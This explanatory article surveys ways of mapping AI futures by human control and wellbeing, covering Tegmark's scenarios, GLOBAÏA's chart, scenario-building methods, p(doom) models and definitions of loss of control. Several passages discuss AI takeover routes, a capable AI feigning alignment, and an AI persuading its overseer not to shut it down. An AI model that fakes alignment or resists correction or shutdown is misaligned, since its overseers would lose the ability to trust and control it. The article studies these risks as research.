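# Mapping Possible AI Futures by Human Control and Wellbeing

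## The two-axis map of AI futures

A two-axis map of AI futures is a chart of where artificial intelligence might lead in the long run. Each dot is one possible future. Its horizontal position shows how much control people keep, and its vertical position shows how well they fare. *How It Could Go*, a web page by GLOBAÏA, a non-profit that turns scientific data into graphics for the public, plots 34 futures this way. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark had already described twelve futures that differ in these two ways.

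Each of these futures is a scenario, a description of something that could happen, not a prediction. Governments and research groups write scenarios when they have to make decisions without knowing how things will turn out. GO-Science, the British government's science office, wrote five for its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* to help policy makers think through what different AI futures would mean for them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes another five, including some in which AI capabilities stop improving. The futures on a two-axis map are usually much further off; Tegmark's chapter on his twelve, for example, is subtitled "The Next 10,000 Years".

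The most important technology over that span is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician Irving Good, whom Tegmark quotes, imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every kind of mental work. Good reasoned that designing machines is mental work too, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Aguirre (2023) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, hold far more in mind at once, and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation.

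### Alignment and control

Good's proviso contains two hopes, that the machine will be well disposed and that people will be able to control it. The first is what AI researchers call alignment, which means that a system's goals match those of its makers or users. Control means that people can override, modify or shut down the system, whatever its goals. *Faster Than Oversight*, the longer GLOBAÏA site that includes the map, gives the example of a parent, who is often aligned with a child but is not controlled by the child. GLOBAÏA credits the distinction to *Control Inversion*, a 2025 essay by Aguirre.

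Control and alignment can exist separately. A laboratory might have a working off switch for a system whose goals it distrusts. Another system might share its makers' goals but be impossible for them to stop, and it might refuse an instruction because it disagreed. GLOBAÏA points out that a capable system benefits from pretending to be aligned, whatever its real goals are. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of alignment, and it doesn't show whether the off switch works.

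Not everyone separates alignment from control this sharply. Conitzer observes in *Ant-Aligned Humans* that people usually think of alignment as leaving humans a significant degree of control. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines solving the problem as getting the main benefits of superintelligence while avoiding a loss of control. If a machine shared human goals but took charge without asking, GLOBAÏA would call it aligned but uncontrolled. On Carlsmith's definition it looks like a failure, even if the machine ruled kindly. A two-axis map needs the narrower sense of alignment, which leaves out control, because with the broader one it couldn't show a future in which a friendly AI is in charge.

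Alignment and control both apply to an AI system and the people who use it. The map's horizontal axis instead shows whether humanity as a whole can still set goals for its future and reliably achieve them. A population can lose that ability to other people even if every AI system follows its instructions.

### GLOBAÏA's map

GLOBAÏA charts 26 ways humans and AI might coexist, which it describes as ranging from "egalitarian utopia" to "cosmic coalition". Readers can overlay eight routes to an AI takeover on the chart. Clicking a scenario opens a short narrative and the older story it echoes.

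The 34 "plausible AI futures" in GLOBAÏA's own summary are the 26 outcomes plus the eight takeover routes. Adding them together is odd, because a takeover route is a sequence of events by which AI systems come to hold decisive power, and several routes can lead to the same outcome. For counting outcomes, 26 is the better starting point.

GLOBAÏA concludes from the chart that "most scenarios involve surrendering control" and that the bad scenarios are the ones nobody can reverse. It bases the first conclusion on how the dots cluster. Readers can check this by counting dots, although the result depends on which scenarios GLOBAÏA chose to include. The second conclusion must come from the narratives or from GLOBAÏA's own judgement, because neither axis measures whether people could undo a future once they were in it.

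On the longer site, the map appears near the end, after charts on computing power, spending, recorded accidents and slow regulation. A dial next to it shows 17 scenarios for how fast AI might pass from human level to superintelligence, ordered from safest to most dangerous. GLOBAÏA introduces the map by contrasting futures in which medicine has largely solved disease and energy is abundant with irreversible catastrophes. By then, readers have been through a long argument for concern and are likely to see the cluster of low-control dots as more evidence for it.

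According to its method note, GLOBAÏA compiled the scenarios from published thought experiments, academic papers and expert speculation. It presents them as the range of possibilities that people discuss in AI safety and governance, "not predictions or forecasts". The site's front page, GLOBAÏA's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, presents them as the organisation's own synthesis of the expert literature.

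The note gives no rule for placing the dots, so two careful readers could put the same narrative in different spots. GLOBAÏA is stricter with some of its other charts. It grades the evidence for each of 53 ways AI could cause harm, and its chart of experts' probabilities of catastrophe shows only figures the experts stated themselves. The scenario map has no comparable safeguard, so its positions are best read as editorial judgements.

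GLOBAÏA describes the site as an educational tool and says people should not cite it as a primary research source. It says it takes no side on specific policies, but it does not claim to be neutral on whether AI risk deserves serious public attention. The map is therefore a reasonable introduction to the range of futures people have imagined, though researchers who want data will need to consult the works it is based on.

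### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

*Life 3.0* is one of those works. GLOBAÏA lists it among its sources, and "egalitarian utopia" is one of Tegmark's scenarios. Tegmark says his list is not exhaustive and that he chose it to span the spectrum of possibilities. Conn (2017) summarised the list in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In the scenarios, cyborgs are people who have merged their bodies with machines, and uploads are human minds that run as software.

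- Libertarian Utopia: humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligent machines live side by side because property rights protect them all.
- Benevolent Dictator: an AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve.
- Egalitarian Utopia: humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace with no private property and a guaranteed income.
- Gatekeeper: a superintelligence does little except stop anyone from building another, which holds technology back for ever.
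- Protector God: an all-powerful AI works for human happiness from hiding and lets people feel that they run their own lives.
- Enslaved God: humans lock up a superintelligence and use the wealth and technology it produces, for good or ill.
- Conquerors: AI takes over and gets rid of humanity by some method that people do not even understand.
- Descendants: AIs gradually take humanity's place, and people come to regard them with a parent's pride.
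- Zookeeper: an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like animals in a zoo and hate it.
- 1984: a human surveillance state permanently bans the research that would lead to superintelligence.
- Reversion: society goes back to living without modern technology, in the style of the Amish.
- Self-Destruction: humanity wipes itself out by other means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease, before it builds a superintelligence.

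### The four corners

Four of the twelve mark out the corners of a two-axis map. The placements below follow from Tegmark's descriptions and are not GLOBAÏA's coordinates.

| | People fare well | People fare badly |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | Egalitarian Utopia | 1984 |
| Humans do not keep control | Protector God | Conquerors |

Egalitarian Utopia has no superintelligent AI, and everyone gets a basic income and free software to explore as they like, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*. People keep control partly because there is no superintelligence to take it from them. This world's weakness is that it may not last, since its inhabitants might create a superintelligence anyway.

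Humans also rule in the 1984 scenario. They decided to stop the technology and can enforce that decision, so the scenario sits at the high end of the control axis if the axis measures only whether humans or machines are in charge. But most of the people under surveillance have no more say over their future than they would have under an AI, so the scenario would sit much lower if the axis measured how much control ordinary citizens have.

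The AI in Protector God intervenes only in ways that let people keep feeling in charge, and it hides well enough that many doubt it exists. If asked, the inhabitants would say they were happy and free, but they would be wrong about being free. Benevolent Dictator belongs near the same corner, but there everyone knows that the AI rules. In Tegmark's description, the AI has ended poverty and disease and has divided the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including a pious one, a hedonistic one and one for wildlife. People can move between sectors, but everyone wears a bracelet that can watch, sedate or execute the wearer, and nobody anywhere may harm another person, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence. Most people find their lives fulfilling. Some would like more freedom to shape their society, but they keep quiet because defying the AI would be suicidal.

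In Conquerors, humans lose both control and wellbeing. Even an AI without malice could cause this, because it may see humans as a threat or a nuisance, or have goals that clash with theirs. Zookeeper is close by on the map, but some humans survive in it.

Other scenarios on the list are harder to place. Enslaved God scores high on control, but its position on the wellbeing axis depends entirely on what the humans in charge choose to do, so it is closer to a vertical line than a dot. Libertarian Utopia is hard to place on the control axis. In its human-only zones, people write their own rules, ban machines of human-level intelligence and live more comfortably than most people do today. Outside those zones, superintelligent AIs own most of the computing power, and no one can challenge them. Human self-government therefore lasts only as long as the machines respect property rights, and Tegmark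 doubts they would have much reason to, since they need nothing from humans.

### What the map is for

People commonly call AI futures good or bad, which combines two questions: who decides and how people live. The Protector God scenario shows why it helps to ask them separately. One person may call that world good because everyone in it is happy, while another calls it bad because the people in it aren't in charge. They may agree on every fact about it, and a two-axis map lets them see that they disagree about what to value.

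Tegmark also keeps the questions apart. He opens his chapter with seven questions about what readers want. One is whether humans or machines should be in control, and another is whether to maximise positive experiences, minimise suffering or leave the matter to sort itself out. Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* likewise asks who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. Tegmark thinks it is a mistake to ask what will happen, because that treats the future as settled when people can still influence it. He wants readers to decide which futures they prefer so that they can steer towards them. A list of scenarios can help with this even if it doesn't include how likely each one is.

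The separation also matters to people who do want probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the possible outcomes of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, into branches. It uses p₁ for the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ for the probability that it then takes over, and p₃ for the probability that after a takeover its goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humankind. A takeover with conflicting goals is hostile and has probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃, while a benign one has probability p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃). Suppose two forecasters both put p₁ at 0.8 and p₂ at 0.5, so they agree on a 40% chance of AI taking over. If one sets p₃ at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, the first sees a 36% chance of a hostile takeover and the second only 8%, a difference that would not show up if they were asked only about losing control.

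That scheme assigns no existential risk from AI to branches without a takeover. This is correct for the paper's purpose, but it classes both 1984 and Egalitarian Utopia as safe. A two-axis map shows how people fare in every future, including those where AI never takes power.

A more basic objection to the whole exercise comes from AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which argues that narratives about long-term AI risk treat a speculative assumption, that AI as capable as humans will exist, as a given. Policy makers then plan for its arrival instead of treating it as an outcome to promote or avoid. Tegmark's list partly escapes this objection because 1984, Reversion and Egalitarian Utopia have no superintelligence, two of them by choice. But all three show restraint only in an exaggerated form, with a police state, a return to farming or the abolition of property.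 None of the twelve futures is an ordinary democracy that decides not to build superintelligence and otherwise continues much as before. AlgorithmWatch also warns of false precision, in which mathematical-looking arguments hide how little anyone knows about the future. A chart that gives each future an exact position without a stated rule for choosing it is open to the same criticism.

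## How sets of scenarios are built and arranged

A map of possible futures can show only the futures its makers thought to include. People who write AI scenarios commonly find them in four ways. They collect futures that others have described, cross two uncertainties to make a grid, work through the combinations of many factors, or draw a tree that splits at each major event. The choice of method affects which futures are left out and how easily a reader can notice what is missing.

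### Collecting futures

The simplest approach is to gather descriptions from books, papers, films and conversations and merge the near-duplicates. GLOBAÏA compiled its map this way. The result depends on where the collector looks, and every kind of source has its own gaps.

Fiction is probably the best-known source of AI futures, as Avin notes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), a review of nine tools for thinking about where the technology could lead. Novelists and film-makers can imagine anything, but they have to entertain, and extreme scenarios tend to sell. Films also need something visible to show, so they usually depict AIs as robots and give less attention to software spread across a network. Experts argue more carefully in their books, though often from within one discipline, and their predictions tend to be inaccurate. Surveys record what people believe but not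 why. Groups drawn from several disciplines can consider a wider range of issues, but they can fall into groupthink.

Avin also worries that attention swings between utopia and dystopia and skips the futures in between, a pattern the biologist Drew Endy calls "the half pipe of doom". A set of scenarios drawn from famous thought experiments will have the same gap, which may be why Tegmark's list has no ordinary democracy that simply decides against superintelligence.

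Avin does not claim that his collection is exhaustive, and he admits that his examples reflect the region, language and disciplines he knows best. He suggests looking at AI stories as a whole and asking which ones dominate without good reason. He would also like to see more role-play, in which experts and other participants act out a scenario together. His survey led to one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*. Role-play can produce futures that nobody has written down, because each player has to respond to moves that no single author planned.

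A set of scenarios collected from existing descriptions includes only futures that somebody thought worth describing, so it gives no sign of which possible futures are missing.

### Two-by-two grids

Scenario planners build a two-by-two grid by first listing factors that are important to the future but uncertain. They pick two, name the opposite extremes of each, and describe the world in each of the four quarters.

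The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a grid of this kind in 2024. One dimension is how much priority the global system for governing AI gives to safety and responsibility, and the other is how much it gives to inclusion and access. In the ideal scenario, the system achieves both aims, and trustworthy AI benefits everyone. In the two second-best scenarios, it pursues one aim at the expense of the other. In the worst scenario, it achieves neither. The OECD discusses the same themes in all four scenarios, including jobs, the environment, competition between firms and shifts in global power.

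The OECD wants more of both dimensions, so the set-up determines how the four worlds rank before anyone writes a scenario. The grid has no quadrant for a world that is safe and open but goes badly for some other reason.

In November 2023, a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a research project that collected more than 150 views of life in 2040, built a different grid from two questions. The first is whether ordinary people can see how AI affects their lives and make choices about it. The second is whether AI systems can recognise that an instruction would break the law or violate human rights, and refuse it. The contributor took the idea of refusal from American military training, which teaches service members to reject illegal orders.

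| | AI can refuse unlawful instructions | AI cannot refuse them |
|---|---|---|
| People can make choices about AI | Careful Choices | AI as Infrastructure |
| People cannot | Angel on the King's Shoulder | And Then It Got Worse |

The essayist thinks "Careful Choices" is the healthiest of these worlds. In "AI as Infrastructure", AI systems resemble corporations, which are influential but largely subject to human decisions. "Angel on the King's Shoulder" is a benevolent dictatorship whose rulers use AI as an ethical monitor. "And Then It Got Worse" has no refusals in either direction, and the essayist considers it close to conditions in the 2020s. None of the four requires an AI as generally capable as a human.

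Most dimensions of these grids are causes, such as whether governments put safety first or whether developers train an AI to refuse illegal orders. A map of control and wellbeing shows the outcomes of such decisions. A minister could use the OECD's grid to think about what would follow if governments neglected access to AI. The same minister could learn from GLOBAÏA's map that a future is bleak, but not which decision leads there. The essayist's question about ordinary people is harder to classify as a cause or an outcome, since being able to refuse AI is already a form of control.

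The distinction also affects what a reader can learn from how the scenarios are spread across the chart. A grid has one scenario in each quarter because its makers put one there. On a map of outcomes, the dots can cluster, and the clusters would be informative if the makers had sampled the possible futures fairly.

The grid's four cells cover every combination of yes-or-no answers to the two questions about 2040, but very different worlds can share a cell. The cell "And Then It Got Worse" could be a police state that watches everyone with software it controls, or a consumer economy in which firms quietly let AI decide who gets a loan. Separating the two would require a third question, and probably a fourth.

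### Combining many factors

Morphological analysis allows for those extra questions. Analysts list several factors, give each a few possible values and consider every combination. For example, four factors with three values each give 81 combinations. The analysts then remove the combinations whose values contradict each other.

| Factor | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI | Below human level | Human level | Superintelligent |
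| Who makes the major decisions | Elected governments | A small group of people | AI systems |
| Leading developers | One | A few | Many |
| International arrangement | Open rivalry | Shared safety rules | A single licensed project |

Choosing one value from each row gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, but some make no sense. An AI below human level is unlikely to be making the world's major decisions, so removing that pair leaves eight of the nine ways to combine the top two rows. A single licensed project cannot coexist with a few leading developers or with many, so removing those two pairs leaves seven of the nine ways to combine the bottom two rows. That leaves 8 × 7 = 56 futures.

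AI systems make the major decisions in 14 of the 56 futures, or a quarter. An analyst who believes people could never stay in charge of a superintelligence would also strike out the futures that combine superintelligence with rule by governments or by a small group. That would leave 42 futures, with AI making the major decisions in 14 of them, or a third. The share of futures without human control would rise only because the analyst had a stricter idea of what is consistent.

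#### The British scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes how the office used this method to build its 2023 scenarios, which the report updates. The office consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extremes for each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing every outcome against every other ruled out 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. The experts then voted on the 13 that passed and kept the five they judged most diverse and informative.

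For the update, the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from what it does to their jobs. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, allowing 15,625 combinations. The extra detail helps distinguish scenarios that would look the same on a chart of technical progress alone. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2, because many more developers compete at the frontier in Open Frontier and malicious users benefit too.

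The office added Augmented Growth, in which AI creates an economic boom while people stay involved in most tasks, partly to balance risks and opportunities better than the 2023 set did. Even with six uncertainties, the set has gaps. The office generally assumes that adoption rises with capability, though it acknowledges that very capable AI might see little use, for example because of legal barriers or public resistance. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test their own policies against each future. It does not estimate how likely any of the five scenarios is.

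#### Five scenarios from 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Özcan and colleagues wrote their scenarios, reduced 25 initial factors to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development. The team wanted the factors to be as independent as possible, so it dropped those it saw mainly as causes or consequences of others. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. This filter makes sense for building scenarios, but it removes the kind of outcome that a wellbeing axis is supposed to show.

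Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude. For example, it ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not make AI such a high national security priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring. It also left out worlds that have powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but no large-scale misuse. It excluded this combination "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policy makers planning ahead, so the omission is not evidence that open models must lead to disaster.

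The four exclusions that the Centre for Future Generations lists leave 210 of the 512 combinations when applied strictly. (The wording of the open-weight rule contradicts its coding, but both give the same total.) The team then used its judgement to group similar futures into about ten storylines, which it changed in response to outside experts and the news. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts suggested that it could settle into a long standoff, so the published scenario has both endings. Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's prompted the team to add an ending to the scenario in which AI progress takes off.

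Özcan and colleagues summarize a much larger analysis by placing their five scenarios on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. They warn that neither axis is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate. Readers of a chart like this have to look at the analysis behind it to see how much it covers.

#### Tens of millions of futures

Kyle Kilian, an AI risk researcher, tried the method on a much larger scale. His worksheet for *AI Alternative Futures* has 14 factors, which he calls dimensions, including how fast AI improves, who builds it and how well governments cooperate. Posting online as Kakili, he wrote that without any ranking the output was "in the tens of millions of options". Four of the dimensions have four possible values and the other ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations, at the low end of his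 estimate.

Analysts can check 15 million scenarios for consistency without reading each one, because they need to compare only pairs of values from different dimensions. Kilian's worksheet has 981 such pairs, and rejecting one removes many scenarios at once. Kilian planned to narrow the list further by asking people how plausible each value was and how it would affect security. Rating values individually has a weakness, because two developments can each be plausible but unlikely to occur together.

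Morphological analysis covers every combination of the values the analysts chose, but it omits any value they forgot. Kilian's values for where advanced AI is developed are the United States and Western Europe, the Asia-Pacific region, and Africa or Latin America. So none of his 15 million futures has a Gulf state building it first.

### Branching trees

A tree also shows the order of events. It starts from the present, splits on whether something happens, and splits again only on the branches where the next question matters. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner arrange AI futures this way in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Besides the splits on arrival (p₁), takeover (p₂) and misalignment (p₃), their April 2026 version has a fourth, on whether an AI that begins with good goals is corrigible. Corrigible here means that the AI can correct those goals as circumstances change and keep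 them sound as it improves itself, and p₄ is the probability that it isn't corrigible.

Growiec and Prettner ask about corrigibility only after an AI with good goals has taken over. The other three branches end earlier, two with people still in charge and one in "doom", their term for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They use "cornucopia" for a world of extreme abundance under a well-disposed AI.

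| Ending | Probability | If every split is 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI, life much as before | 1 − p₁ | 50% |
| Transformative AI, people still in charge | p₁(1 − p₂) | 25% |
| Takeover, early doom | p₁p₂p₃ | 12.5% |
| Takeover, delayed doom | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄ | 6.25% |
| Takeover, cornucopia | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) | 6.25% |

The probability of doom is the sum of the two doom rows, about 19% with even odds. Growiec and Prettner get almost the same figure, 19.5%, by treating transformative AI as certain and setting p₂ and p₃ at 0.3 and p₄ at 0.5. But the chance of transformative AI with people still in charge rises from 25% to 70%. Growiec and Prettner use these numbers only as illustrations.

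Any future must end up on exactly one branch of a tree, but some branches can be more detailed than others. The fourth split divided one AI takeover ending into two, so takeovers went from two of four endings to three of five, although the chance of a takeover did not change. Some possibilities have no branch of their own. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible, so no path leads back to human control. They also leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, and they point out that the total risk from AI must be higher as a result.

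#### How much risk is abundance worth?

Growiec and Prettner add an economic model to the tree. In it, a benevolent planner chooses on humanity's behalf between a world without an AI takeover and a gamble on one. Without a takeover, AI poses no risk of extinction, but human thinking remains the bottleneck in production, so consumption grows by 1.75% a year. After a takeover, machines do everything, including management and politics, and growth depends on how fast they can build more computers and robots. The baseline assumes growth of 30% a year and enough energy to sustain it.

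The planner values consumption C according to the formula u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ) and counts death as zero. θ measures aversion to risk and determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At the baseline of θ = 1.5, utility stays below 2 however rich people become. The planner also discounts the future by 3% a year.

Let W₀ be the total welfare of the world without a takeover and W_A that of cornucopia. If a misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately, the gamble's expected welfare is (1 − p₃)W_A. The planner is indifferent when this equals W₀, so the threshold is p₃ = 1 − W₀/W_A, or 0.28% in the baseline. (One passage in *The Economics of p(doom)* gives 0.0028%, but the accompanying table has the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Ordinary growth already provides 99.72% of the welfare of cornucopia, so the planner would be risking all of that for a very small gain.

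The planner discounts the future, so it is more willing to accept extinction that comes later. If extinction were certain, the planner would take the gamble only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the risk grew steadily with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never take the gamble.

These results depend heavily on θ. At θ = 1, where utility has no upper limit, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction rises from 0.28% to 45%. At θ = 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most estimates of people's risk aversion fall there. But those estimates come from individuals, and the two economists concede that nobody knows whether they apply to human extinction.

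The tolerable risk also depends on the starting level of consumption, which the model measures as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. The published thresholds imply a multiple of about 47,000, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. With a multiple of 100, the same formula gives a tolerable risk of about 6%, so the 0.28% figure is unreliable. The case for caution still holds, because 6% is below the 10 to 25% chance of doom that some heads of AI companies have mentioned.

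Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop the development of AI. Even at θ = 1, the planner would be willing to give up 87.5% of consumption permanently to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety and alignment research.

The planner cares about consumption and survival, and about control only as far as it affects them. Growiec and Prettner list the loss of agency and purpose among the side effects that could eventually endanger humanity, but the planner doesn't count living under an AI's rule as a harm in itself. The best outcome in the model is cornucopia, where people have permanently given up control.

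## What the control axis measures

Unlike Growiec and Prettner's model, a two-axis map gives control its own axis, so the mapmaker needs a way to tell more control from less. GLOBAÏA labels its axis in two slightly different ways, as how much control "humanity keeps" and how much "humans retain", but doesn't explain it further.

"Control" could refer to at least four quantities: people's power to direct AI systems and shut them down, their ability to get what they care about whatever the AI systems are doing, how many people share control, and whether people could regain it after losing it. In a story about a robot uprising, humanity loses control in all four senses at once. In several of Tegmark's scenarios, people lose control in some senses but keep it in others, so a scenario's position on the axis depends on which quantity the mapmaker had in mind.

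### Control over AI systems

Writers on AI risk often use "control" to mean control over the AI itself. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found no agreed one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Some researchers reserve the term for superintelligence, while a bill in the US Senate would include even an AI that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

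Carey and Everitt (2023) define one version of this control mathematically in *Human Control*. They start from corrigibility, by which they mean that an AI follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. (Growiec and Prettner use the same word for an AI's ability to correct its own goals.) Without the condition about influence, an AI could follow every instruction and still avoid shutdown by talking its overseer out of using the off switch. Carey and Everitt's variant, "shutdown instructability", implies that the system shuts down when it should, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user.

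A property like this describes one AI system and its overseer, so it is little help in placing humanity on a map. A perfectly obedient system could belong to a dictator, and a world without AI, like Reversion, would have no system to which the property could apply.

### Setting and achieving goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people care less about controlling things than about getting what they want from life. They give the example of a farmer who can't cook and goes hungry even after a great harvest. They define being in control as choosing plausible goals that would not come about on their own, and reliably achieving them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states.

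The definition's conditions exclude some odd cases. Nobody controls whether the sun rises, because it will rise whatever people do. A lottery winner didn't control the outcome, because nobody can win reliably without cheating. What counts as attainable also changes over time. Landing on the Moon was unattainable for most of human history but became a plausible goal in the twentieth century.

Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets the goals and "system" for the means of achieving them. An entity can be a person, a company, a country or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. Even an AI can be an entity if it pursues goals consistently enough. An entity can also be part of its own system. For example, the United States set the goal of reaching the Moon and pursued it through a programme that employed up to 400,000 people.

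An entity is in control of a goal if it has a system available that can reliably achieve that goal. It can therefore control one goal and not another. For example, a family might reliably feed itself but have no means of keeping its country out of a war. To be in control in general, an entity must set only plausible goals and have an adequate system for each.

By that general test, people could stay in control by wanting less. Villagers who have given up hope of curing infections would pass more easily than a hospital that keeps trying and sometimes fails. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring that an entity be free to set and change its goals. But they leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. Two mapmakers could therefore use the same definition but place the same future differently because they had different goals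 in mind.

#### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues list four things an entity needs to be in control, and often illustrate them with an office heating system.

The entity must be able to set goals and reset them. To control temperature, for example, someone has to choose a target, such as 20°C give or take two degrees, and be able to change it later. Resetting matters because plans fail. A job seeker whose applications all fail has to apply elsewhere or decide to retire early.

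Control also requires a control loop, which consists of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening and then sensing again. A thermostat does this with a thermometer and a heater. A government does it with statistics, ministers and officials, and will decide badly if its model of the country is poor.

The system must have "requisite variety", the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for the range of responses it needs to cope with changes in its surroundings. The heater has to be strong enough for a blizzard, and a thermostat that read the temperature once a year would fail with any heater. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system could do and what it will do. A powerful heater doesn't help if its settings never let it run at full power. For a democracy, they include the ability to correct its own mistakes, which it loses if elections are too far apart or if nobody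 can remove a dangerous leader between them.

Finally, the parts of the system need sufficiently aligned goals. A delivery company depends on drivers who try to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter whether they also want to learn the guitar. Alignment in this sense applies to employees and government departments as well as to AI.

Variety and alignment can work against each other. Strict rules keep drivers' behavior aligned, but they also limit how drivers can respond when a road closes. The surveillance state in *1984* is an extreme case. It punishes all dissent, so it gets obedience but loses many of the people who would have noticed its mistakes. Tighter control over the parts can therefore make the whole less able to achieve its goals, which is hard to represent on a single axis from less to more control.

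#### Levels of control

A person can have control at one level and none at another. Chin and colleagues distinguish operational goals, such as delivering today's parcels, from tactical and strategic ones, with ideals above them all. A delivery driver decides how to steer but not which markets the company enters, and the company can direct its deliveries without deciding how each driver steers.

The distinction between operational and strategic control explains why Protector God is so hard to place. Its inhabitants have a great deal of operational control, since they choose their jobs, friends and homes and usually get what they choose. But they have no strategic control, because the hidden AI can overrule any decision about where civilisation is heading.

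Some writers object that humanity cannot lose control because it never had it. The word "retain" in GLOBAÏA's label does imply that humanity has some control to keep. Chin and colleagues reply that no entity has ever had absolute control, since no system can cope with every disturbance, but that people still need a way to distinguish situations they can steer from those they can't. The right-hand end of the axis therefore needs a definition. It could mean absolute control or as much control as people have today.

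### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Philosophers have long distinguished power over other people from the power to do things. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses this distinction to separate three ways AI could leave humans without power.

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't do and have no right to that power.
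- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a good life, for example by finding food and shelter, forming relationships or doing something meaningful.
- Disenfranchisement: humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The word "illegitimate" is there because people often accept someone else's power over them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this and benefit from it, so it would be strange to say the coach disempowers them.

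A population can suffer one of these losses without the others. An AI could direct human labour by getting rich and hiring people, which might leave its employees better able to live as they like. In Protector God, everyone is disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Whether the AI also dominates people depends on what makes power legitimate. On one view that Bales discusses, power over people is legitimate if its holder uses it for their benefit, as the AI does, so it does not dominate them. On another view, people are dominated if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens, so the AI dominates everyone on Earth.

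Bales also rejects a simple argument that any power AI gains must come from people. One party can gain power over others only at their expense, but more than one party can gain the power to do things. When a researcher cures cancer, for example, both the researcher and the patients become more powerful. Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, a society becomes less able to settle disputes, even though no AI has taken charge of them. So the left-hand end of the axis doesn't have to mean that machines are in control, and AI far weaker than superintelligence could move a dot left.

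### Control by a few people

Under Bales's definition, humanity is disenfranchised only if humans as a species lose their influence. If a single dictator decided everything on a whim, humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. The definition suits his subject, AI systems seizing power. He mentions separately that a group of people might use AI to seize power and disempower everyone else.

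A map that treats humanity as one unit also doesn't show how control is divided among people, so it can place the police state of *1984* beside a democracy at the far right. Only the vertical axis, wellbeing, could then separate them, and it would not if the police state kept its citizens healthy and fairly content.

Researchers who classify AI risks usually keep these problems apart. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the large-scale risks discussed in 86 academic papers into 13 categories. "Control" covers AI systems that act against human interests, and "Power" covers the concentration of military, economic or political power among those who have AI. "Democracy" and "Irreversible change" are also separate categories. The taxonomy records which risks academics discuss, without assessing how plausible each one is. *AI National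 Security Scenarios* likewise lists "global tyranny due to AI control by a single unconstrained actor" separately from losing control to a rogue superintelligence.

Even the question of who holds control has more than one part, including how concentrated power over AI is and whether ordinary people have a say in its use. The forum post *Ranking the endgames of AI development* describes one future in which a few firms operate superintelligent AI but society chooses its values, and another in which many people or groups each control their own superintelligence. Power over the machines is concentrated in the first and spread out in the second, but ordinary people have a say in both. Özcan and colleagues give concentration its own axis but apply it to the development of AI, which could be in few hands even if the public had a say in how people used the results.

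#### How obedient AI could concentrate power

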